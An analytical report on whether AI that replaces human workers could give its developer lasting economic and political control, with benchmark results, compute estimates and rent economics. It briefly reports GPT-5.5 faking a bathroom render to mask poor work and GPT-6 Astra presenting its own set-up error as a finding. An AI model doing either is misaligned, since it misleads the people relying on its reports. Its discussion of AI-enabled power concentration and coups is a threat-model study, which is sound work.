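# AI that replaces human workers: the economic advantage it could give a developer, and whether that advantage could become stable control

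## The argument from replacing workers to holding control

A drop-in replacement is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can take over a human worker's job without anyone reorganising the work around it. Some researchers think the developer, meaning the company or state project that builds and runs such systems, could supply the equivalent of millions of workers. They argue that the developer or its home country could turn the proceeds into economic power that no rival could match, and then into lasting political or military control. Others think the argument fails at an early step. It has at least six steps, and people who reject the conclusion may disagree about which one fails.

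### What a drop-in replacement would do

An accounts clerk at a building supplies firm opens emailed invoices, matches each one to an order, writes to the supplier when the quantities disagree, asks the warehouse whether missing pallets have arrived, and schedules the payment. Invoice software helps with this, but only after suppliers start sending a standard form and someone connects the software to the ledger. A person still has to deal with whatever does not fit. A drop-in AI replacement would use the clerk's login and inbox and get the instruction a new clerk gets in the first two weeks, and the warehouse manager would keep answering the same questions from the same address.

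Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in June 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted an agent that would join a company, learn how it works as a new hire does, message colleagues on Slack and spend weeks completing a large project alone. He thought the chatbots of the time lacked the background a new employee picks up in the first month, could not use a computer as a person does, and could not work on a problem for long. Assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, he estimated that the models of 2024 could do a few minutes' worth of coherent work, and that millions of tokens would amount to several months' worth.

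Firms could use a drop-in worker without the slow rebuilding of workflows that weaker systems require. *Situational Awareness* therefore suggests that firms may still be integrating the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrives, so the economic value of AI could jump. Rivals and governments would then have less time to respond than they had with electricity or the computer.

Forecasters were using a similar measure before the phrase became popular. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, three of them gave median estimates of how long it would be before AI could automate 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil 40. Aschenbrenner's own date, 2027, drew immediate criticism. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.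 Axios (2024) noted that the essay relied heavily on projection and that Aschenbrenner had a new investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a human can. The phrase is now used in policy writing. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes three camps: those who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, those who expect the change to take several decades, and those who expect AI to create more work than it removes.

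"Remote" restricts the idea to cognitive labour, which is work that a person can do entirely through thought, language and a computer. This includes the clerk's job but excludes the warehouse manager's, because the manager has to go and count pallets.

### Labour, capital and rent

Economists usually treat the output of a firm or a country as the joint product of labour and capital. Physical capital means factories, machines, robots, power plants and other produced equipment. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the standard form:

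Y = K^α × (X × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, X is the quality of the technology, and α is capital's share of output. With α at one third, a common textbook value, eight times the labour with the same capital produces only four times the output. For example, eight times as many builders sharing the same cranes would get in each other's way. Getting eight times the output also requires eight times the capital.

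Labour has always been harder to expand than the capital in that equation. A society can build a second factory in a year or two, but raising and training a second workforce takes about two decades, and nobody can own that workforce. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, meaning that it can replace people at a fixed rate however much of it is already in use. L then becomes the number of people plus the number of AI workers, weighted by how productive each is. AI workers run on compute, the chips and data centres that an economy can manufacture, so output can be used to buy more labour, which then produces more output.

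Tools that make the clerk faster do not complete this loop. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) makes the same distinction between AI that assists people and AI agents that match them at their tasks and can replicate themselves. Each running copy still takes up compute, but the developer has to train the system only once, and every copy has everything the first one learned. Perfect substitution of AI for workers is also a strong assumption, and Sytsma (2026) acknowledges that economists more often model technology as making human labour more valuable.

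How much of the savings a developer can keep depends on its competition, even when the technology is the same. Suppose the clerk costs the firm $50,000 a year, and a copy of the AI clerk costs its developer $5,000 to run, including a normal profit. A developer with no competitors can charge almost $50,000 and collect a rent of nearly $45,000. A rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, earned because rivals cannot offer the same thing. If three developers sell equally good AI clerks, they will bid the price down towards $5,000, the rent will almost disappear, and the savings will go to the firm and its customers.

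### Leverage, dominance, conversion and control

Economic leverage is the ability to change what others do by supplying or withholding something they need. Replacing workers does not guarantee a developer this leverage. If three developers sell equally good AI, a firm that one of them threatens to cut off can switch to another.

Economic dominance is a share of output, or of an essential input, so large that rivals cannot match it by their own investment. Leverage often exists without dominance. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, uses ASML to show how badly a break in trade would hurt. The United States would have to rediscover ASML's advances before it could make more chips. This gives ASML a great deal of leverage but not dominance, because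 a large economy could still develop the machines itself, slowly and at great expense.

Conversion is the step from economic dominance to political or military control. A dominant party may never attempt it, or may try and fail. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, estimates that Standard Oil's founder, John D. Rockefeller, had a fortune worth about 2 per cent of American GDP. The federal government still broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

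Stable control is control that survives attempts by rivals, subjects, insiders and successors to end it. Economic advantage has often produced control that never became stable. Britain, for example, used its industrial lead to build an empire. It then lost its monopoly in machinery through imitation and diffusion (the spread of a technology by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery), as Sytsma recalls in a companion post to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and it also lost the empire.

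The best-known term in this field does not fit neatly into these distinctions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought quotes as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only that an actor could dominate the world, whether or not it would. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may have to be safe from both present and future attacks. On that reading, Bostrom's term already includes much of what stable control means.

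### The six premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers can build drop-in replacements and run them in large numbers. One system that can do the clerk's job is not enough, because a million clerks need a million clerks' worth of compute.
2. The developer keeps much of the value. Competitors, customers, chip suppliers and tax authorities do not take most of it.
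3. The developer's lead grows instead of fading. The gains from being ahead have to compound faster than diffusion helps the followers; Sytsma's name for a lead that widens itself in this way is a decisive economic advantage.
4. The growth reaches the physical economy and becomes dominance. Clerks and programmers, however many, do not pour concrete, so the leader has to turn cognitive labour into factories, robots and power plants.
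5. Dominance converts into political or military control. Whoever already commands the laws and the armies has to give way, join in or become irrelevant.
6. The control lasts.

An ordinary argument about monopoly would not get as far as the fifth premise, because monopolists and governments have depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Rockefeller needed refinery workers, and any government that wanted to crush its opponents needed soldiers willing to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers-advice organisation, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade a great many people that it was at least acceptable, and AI workforces would remove that need.

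Amodei applies the same thought to democracy, which he thinks ultimately depends on the economy needing the population to run. He calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and worries that citizens with no labour to withhold will also lose their say over policy. If he is right, replacing workers would both enrich the developer and weaken the people who might otherwise stop it. This is the best reason to take the chain seriously, because it suggests that converting economic advantage into control would be easier than in the past. It doesn't show that the developer would keep the value or hold its lead.

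### How likely is all of it together?

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If they are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 53 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is below 2 per cent. Someone can therefore consistently think that every premise is more likely than not and that the conclusion is unlikely.

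But the premises are not independent, and accounting for this can change the result a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that one developer pulls far ahead of all the others, and that each premise has a 95 per cent chance of holding if this happens and a 45 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the six premises are independent within each case. Each premise still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now about 37 per cent, three times the earlier figure, because the same event makes all six more likely.

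If the second premise holds, the third may also become less likely. A developer may earn most by selling its AI workers everywhere, but Forethought notes that rivals can train their own models on the output of systems they rent. The relevant probability for each premise is therefore its probability given that the earlier ones hold, and nobody has good estimates of these. The figures above illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

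Even if this chain of events is unlikely, other routes to control through AI may not be. 80,000 Hours also describes an automated military coup, in which someone who commands enough military AI systems seizes a government without first outgrowing anyone economically. The chain could also cause harm without being completed, because if it fails at the fifth link, one company or country still holds enormous leverage over everyone else.

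### Whose control

The party that would hold control could be a company, its head, a state or a group of states, and the argument's difficult premise is different for each.

A company has the most direct claim on the rents, and Forethought expects it to coordinate better than a country would. But it starts small, since according to 80,000 Hours no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. A company also has no army, police or courts, so its hardest step would be turning its economic advantage into control. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that worry him, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He puts AI companies fourth because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He runs one of those companies and admits that the subject is awkward for him.

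Even if a company gained control, its chief executive would not hold that control alone, because chief executives answer to a board and depend on staff who can resign. That dependence would shrink if AI systems replaced the staff as well, a possibility 80,000 Hours raises. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said on a podcast that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", with a certain randomness in who ended up leading the companies.

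A state already taxes, polices and fights, so it meets part of the fifth premise. It may not meet the third, since its own companies will want to sell to the whole world, including followers. For a state, control can also mean control over its own population or over other countries. Amodei describes a world in which several powers each use AI to repress their own people, and none can overcome the others. The premises about outgrowing rivals matter much less for that outcome. States may also act on the argument before anyone knows whether it is sound. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

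A group of states starts from the strongest economic position. No single country produces more than a quarter of world output, but Forethought estimates that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The members would have to agree on whom to exclude and control their own companies. They would also have to trust that the largest member would not later treat its partners as the group had treated everyone else.

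## What counts as a drop-in replacement, and how many a developer could run

The first premise requires AI systems that can do whole jobs and enough compute to run millions of them. At the end of 2026, the compute is less in doubt than the systems' ability. A leading developer probably has enough hardware to do the work of several million people on tasks AI can handle, but in tests of real work, people still reject or repair much of what the systems produce.

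### Tasks, jobs and perfect substitutes

Economists usually track automation by task, such as matching an invoice to an order, using O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, applies this method to AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

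A job is more than its list of tasks. A clerk, for example, also has to notice when a supplier starts invoicing under a new name, and remember which of last week's queries are still unanswered. Most tests of AI leave this work out, because someone has already chosen the task, gathered the files and arranged to check the result. Many jobs also involve work away from the screen. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI, if AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

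AI is a perfect substitute for labour across the economy only if extra copies can move into whatever work is still scarce, including physical work. Suppose an AI clerk is as good as a human one in every respect. A building supplies firm could replace its three clerks with three copies, but a fourth would have nothing to do, because the firm receives only so many invoices. A developer could replace every accounts clerk in the world and still find that the next million copies were worth very little.

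A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let C be the amount of cognitive labour in an economy and P the amount of physical labour, each starting at 1. If they are perfect substitutes, effective labour is

L = (C + P) / 2

and a hundredfold increase in C raises L about fiftyfold. Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. With an elasticity of one half, which is only an illustration here, the formula becomes

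L = 2 / (1/C + 1/P)

and the same hundredfold increase raises L from 1 to 1.98. No number of additional clerks can bring it above 2. Sytsma's model for RAND assumes perfect substitution, so its results describe an economy in which AI has got past this limit.

### Why the last task matters so much

The same limit appears inside a single job. Suppose the clerk handles a disputed invoice in ten steps of six minutes each, an hour in all. AI makes nine of the steps instant, but the tenth, in which the warehouse manager walks over and counts the pallets, still takes six minutes. The firm now settles a dispute ten times faster, but further improvement in the other nine steps would save no more time. Economists call steps like the tenth weak links.

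If AI instantly does the tasks that used to take a fraction f of the working time, and the rest take as long as before, the work speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 when f is 50 per cent, 10 when it is 90 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent. This offers some support for Aschenbrenner's expectation that economic value will jump suddenly when drop-in workers arrive. It also explains how AI could do most of the work in an occupation without much effect on its output.

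The factor is a maximum because the remaining step can get slower. For example, our warehouse manager used to get one question an hour and now gets ten. Something like this happened at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months.

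Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Developers did not have to undo more of their changes, so the extra code was apparently not much worse.

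Output doubled, which is what the formula gives when AI removes half the working time. If writing code were the whole job, an AI that wrote nine-tenths of it might have raised output tenfold. The comparison is rough, because pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work and the developers chose when to start using AI. The gains also came mostly in newer code and barely appeared in the company's older repositories, where a drop-in worker would presumably have to work too. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable site because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. But their data end in April 2026, and the models that other researchers tested in the autumn are considerably stronger.

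In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicted that the least automatable tasks at the company would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also named compute as a constraint that may tighten as the others ease. An AI researcher needs chips to run experiments, so a shortage would hold up its work.

### How much real work AI can finish

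Freelance projects are larger than tasks but smaller than jobs, which makes them a useful intermediate test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete such projects to a standard a paying client would accept. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's overview of the test, *Remote Labor Index*. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $600. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's.

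When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects. Each model had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best models would probably score higher now.

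Often only someone who knows the work would catch the failures. When asked for a 3D model and renders of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the finished room. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from human evaluators. A firm that used AI both to do its design work and to review it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

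The results also cast doubt on a common way of forecasting when AI will be able to do whole jobs. Forecasters often measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person, and extend the trend to weeks or months. But on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Even an AI that could work for a month without losing track of the task might still fail at some ten-minute part of the clerk's day.

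AI models score much higher on other tests of professional work. On APEX-Agents, which sets multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the best model scores 75.5 per cent, according to *APEX Benchmarks*, a page published by Mercor, the company that runs the test. Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter, since much of the Remote Labor Index requires skilled use of design, video and audio software. Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they think even high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

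Epoch AI has come closer to testing a drop-in worker. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own regular work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new hire (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. GPT-6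 Astra ran the experiment, but a researcher's job also includes questioning the set-up when that much data is missing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the first two top Epoch's index of benchmark results. October's score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI would save 65 per cent of the labour, because someone still has to find the third of the requirements that a report missed, and may have to read all of it to do so. The checking can stop once a model reliably gets everything right. This has already happened on a small scale. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step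 in its daily work.

AI companies give their agents larger assignments, with people on hand to step in. OpenAI's November follow-up to its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the tasks that its researchers delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for inference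 code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

These percentages are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and researchers keep a good deal of work for themselves. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Anthropic's results are similar, though it uses a different measure. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

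AI's effects on the wider economy are still hard to find. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 measures of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May seven showed no evidence that it is. The lab did find that employment trends across occupations correlate with how much people use AI to automate work, but not with how much they use it to assist with work. This doesn't establish causation, but it is what one would expect if automating tasks and assisting with them affect jobs differently.

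None of the systems in these tests is a drop-in replacement for the clerk. Their rate of improvement is a better guide to how soon one might arrive than their current scores. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If weak links hold these systems back, their economic effects could remain small for most of that improvement and then grow quickly.

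### Turning tokens into workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's compute would amount to if the company built a drop-in replacement. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch estimated the number of tokens in two ways, one of which was based on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for running models rather than training them. Chips rarely run near their maximum speed, so Epoch assumed that these ran at 5 to 30 per cent of it, which gives about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. Dividing the calculations per day by the calculations per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

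The other method estimates daily tokens from customer use. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an average of 4,000 per message. Adding a quarter for software developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two methods into a median estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is at least plausible, since Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day at the time.

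It is harder to decide how many tokens equal one worker's day. Epoch first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought.

Epoch's second approach was based on how many tokens GPT-5 actually used on tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had given models software tasks and recorded how long each task takes a person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

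The two divisors differ because the lower one estimates how much a person thinks in a day, while the higher one measures how much a model processes to do a day's work. By Epoch's figures, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens an hour, and GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many for an hour's worth of programming. A programmer who knows the code goes straight to the likely fault, whereas an agent may read dozens of files and write out several failed attempts. On other work, a model can need fewer tokens than a person. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer, if the person's tokens are estimated from the time they spend thinking.

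Aschenbrenner's assumption that people think more slowly gives a much larger workforce again.

| Basis for one worker's eight-hour day | Tokens per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's thinking speed, 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | about 400 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | about 24 million |
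| GPT-5 on software tasks, high token use | 8 million | about 2.4 million |

Epoch's combined estimate was a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figures from software tasks are the better guide to how many workers AI could replace, because they count work that a model completed, but they come from one model and one kind of work. Another common method divides a developer's compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain. With the same inputs, it gives only about 100,000 workers.

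A "worker" in this calculation means eight hours of human work each day, not a separate copy of the model, since one copy can run around the clock. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch said explicitly that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. Most of the tokens Epoch counted were answers to ChatGPT's customers, so to run the equivalent of 7 million clerks on the same chips, OpenAI would have had to stop serving almost everyone else.

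At $10 per million tokens, Epoch's figures also imply that a day of software work would cost roughly $8 to $80, or $2,000 to $20,000 for a year of 250 working days. The $5,000 assumed earlier for the AI clerk falls within that range, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. But this estimate leaves out the cost of failed attempts. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects. If it had spent the whole budget on every project, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with about $600 for the professional, and someone would still have had to identify the acceptable ones.

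### The count at the end of 2026

Developers have added much more compute since Epoch made its estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI's capacity for running models grew at the same rate, it would have almost tripled in the 14 months to December 2026. Epoch's median estimate would then be about 20 million workers, with a range of about 1.2 million to 900 million.

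This update is rougher than the original. It assumes that OpenAI has kept the same share of the industry's compute and still uses the same fraction of its own compute to run models. It also assumes that a day's work takes as many tokens as it did with GPT-5. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, but developers also let them think for longer and run a second agent to check the first, as on the Remote Labor Index.

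An estimate for the whole industry supports the same conclusion. In the October 2026 Epoch AI article "Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming," Jason Li and Lynette Bye argued that the compute now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers (about 170 million). A single developer would have only part of that compute. In the rest of the headline, Li and Bye ask whether there is work for so many agents, which is the problem of the fourth clerk on a much larger scale.

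The world's labour force is about 3.7 billion people, so 20 million AI workers would add about half of one per cent. Epoch concluded in 2025 that a workforce of the size it had estimated would be too small to drive explosive growth, even if AI could fully substitute for people. If OpenAI's 20 million grew 2.5-fold a year, they would match the world's labour force in about 2032. OpenAI would also need chips and electricity for nearly 200 times as much compute, unless its models became more efficient. A workforce starting at the top of the range would match the world's labour force in less than two years.

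OpenAI's own use of agents is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a head count. In October its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 for each day of human labour in mid-August. If an agent accomplished as much in a workday as a person, the research staff would in effect have grown almost sevenfold. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, a large share but less than half, for three months of access to the best agents.

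Where a developer puts its AI workers may matter more than how many it has. Twenty million would add only about 0.5% to a global workforce of 3.7 billion. But Epoch estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed only about 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. If a developer's systems could do the work of those employees, it would have about 2,000 AI workers for each of them, though the AI workers would need compute for their experiments as well as to run.

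## How much of the value the developer would keep

If 20 million AI workers each did work that used to cost $50,000 a year, they would replace $1 trillion of wages a year. Their developer might earn far less than that, because competition could leave most of the savings with customers, and the owners of the chips would charge for their use. But even a small share could exceed the profits of any company today.

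### What limits the price

A customer won't pay more for AI than it would pay a person to do the same work, or more than a rival charges for equally good AI. The most a developer can earn on a task is therefore:

rent = (the lower of the human wage and the rival's price, adjusted for quality) − running cost

If an AI costs its developer $5 to do a task that would take $75 of a person's time, it creates $70 of value. Without a rival, the developer can charge almost $75 and keep almost all of that value. If a rival offers equal quality for $8, the developer has to match that price, so it keeps $3 and the customer saves $67.

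Quality can change this result a lot. If the rival's AI makes mistakes that cost the customer an average of $40 to find and fix, its real price is $48, and the better developer can earn $43. A small lead in ability may therefore be very valuable in chip design, where mistakes are expensive, but worth little in matching invoices. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, treats the future market share of "good enough" AI as one of the main uncertainties about the industry.

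The human wage is not a fixed limit either. If AI replaces millions of clerks, they will compete for the remaining work and some will accept less pay. If a person will then do the $75 task for $40, a monopolist's rent falls from $70 to $35. A customer that has to spend $15 checking the AI's work also won't pay the full wage for it.

For a rival's low price to limit what the developer can charge, the rival must also have enough compute to take on more customers. Suppose two developers sell equally good AI clerks, but together they have only enough chips to replace one human clerk in ten. Both can sell everything they produce at close to the human wage, so neither gains by cutting its price. They would bid against each other for more chips, and much of the rent would go to the chips' owners. Since AI workers would at first be few compared with the world's labour force, the early years of drop-in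 replacement could resemble this case more than a price war.

### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations after the Second World War. His estimate covers businesses outside farming and counts only profits above the normal return on investment, which is close to what this report means by rent. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, reports that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the value in the first year. Their share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as patents expired, competitors copied the innovations and better products appeared. On an innovation worth $100 a year, the innovator would get $7 in the first year and less than $1 in the eleventh, and the rest of the value would go to others.

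Nordhaus used these figures to examine the dot-com boom. He calculated that if computer, software and telecommunications companies could keep 90 per cent of the value they created, faster productivity growth would have justified a rise of about $6 trillion in their market value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates of what innovators keep, the justified rise was only $400 billion. He suggested that investors had overestimated how much of the value the companies could keep.

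Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent is an average over very different industries. Pharmaceutical companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the value they create, whereas improvements in weather forecasting mostly benefit the public. AI resembles both, because a leading model is expensive to develop and run, which keeps many competitors out, but information is cheap to copy. The figure is a reason to expect an AI developer to keep a small share, although none of the innovations behind it could replace workers in general.

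### Falling prices and short-lived premiums

The falling price of AI fits this history. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

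Estimates of how fast the cost of using AI falls depend on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold a year on another. Benchmark prices also exclude the cost of the human checking and repair that real work often needs.

The price of an ability falls fastest when it is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices initially fell by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One explanation they offer is that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a developer would have to keep producing new abilities to keep earning high rents. Epoch AI drew a similar conclusion in 2025 from the lag of a year or less between frontier models and the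 best open models that run on a consumer graphics card.

Suppose a developer is alone in the market for six months and then faces an equally good rival for four and a half years. If the costs and prices in the earlier example stay the same, the developer earns $70 per task for six months and $3 after that, an average of $9.70. Over the five years it keeps about 14 per cent of the value, and most of that comes from the first six months. So the length of the lead, which is the subject of the next premise, also affects how much of the value the developer can keep.

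Falling prices don't have to eliminate the rent, because running costs fall too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, since the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability. If the rival's $8 price and the developer's $5 cost both fell 13-fold, the rent would drop from $3 to about 23 cents per task, and the developer would need 13 times as many tasks to earn the same total. That may be possible, since Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than computing costs are falling, which keeps total spending rising.

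### Where the money goes now

Much of a leading developer's revenue can go to its suppliers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, close to 60 per cent of its revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to expensive short-term computing contracts.

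An operating loss doesn't prove that Anthropic earns no rent on the AI it sells, because some of the compute goes into developing future models. Net losses are even weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, points out that the $80 billion loss in the first half came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose. Cash flow in those six months was a positive $3.9 billion.

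Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a rival charged less, Anthropic's revenue could fall while most of these payments stayed the same. But the contracts also secure compute that its rivals want.

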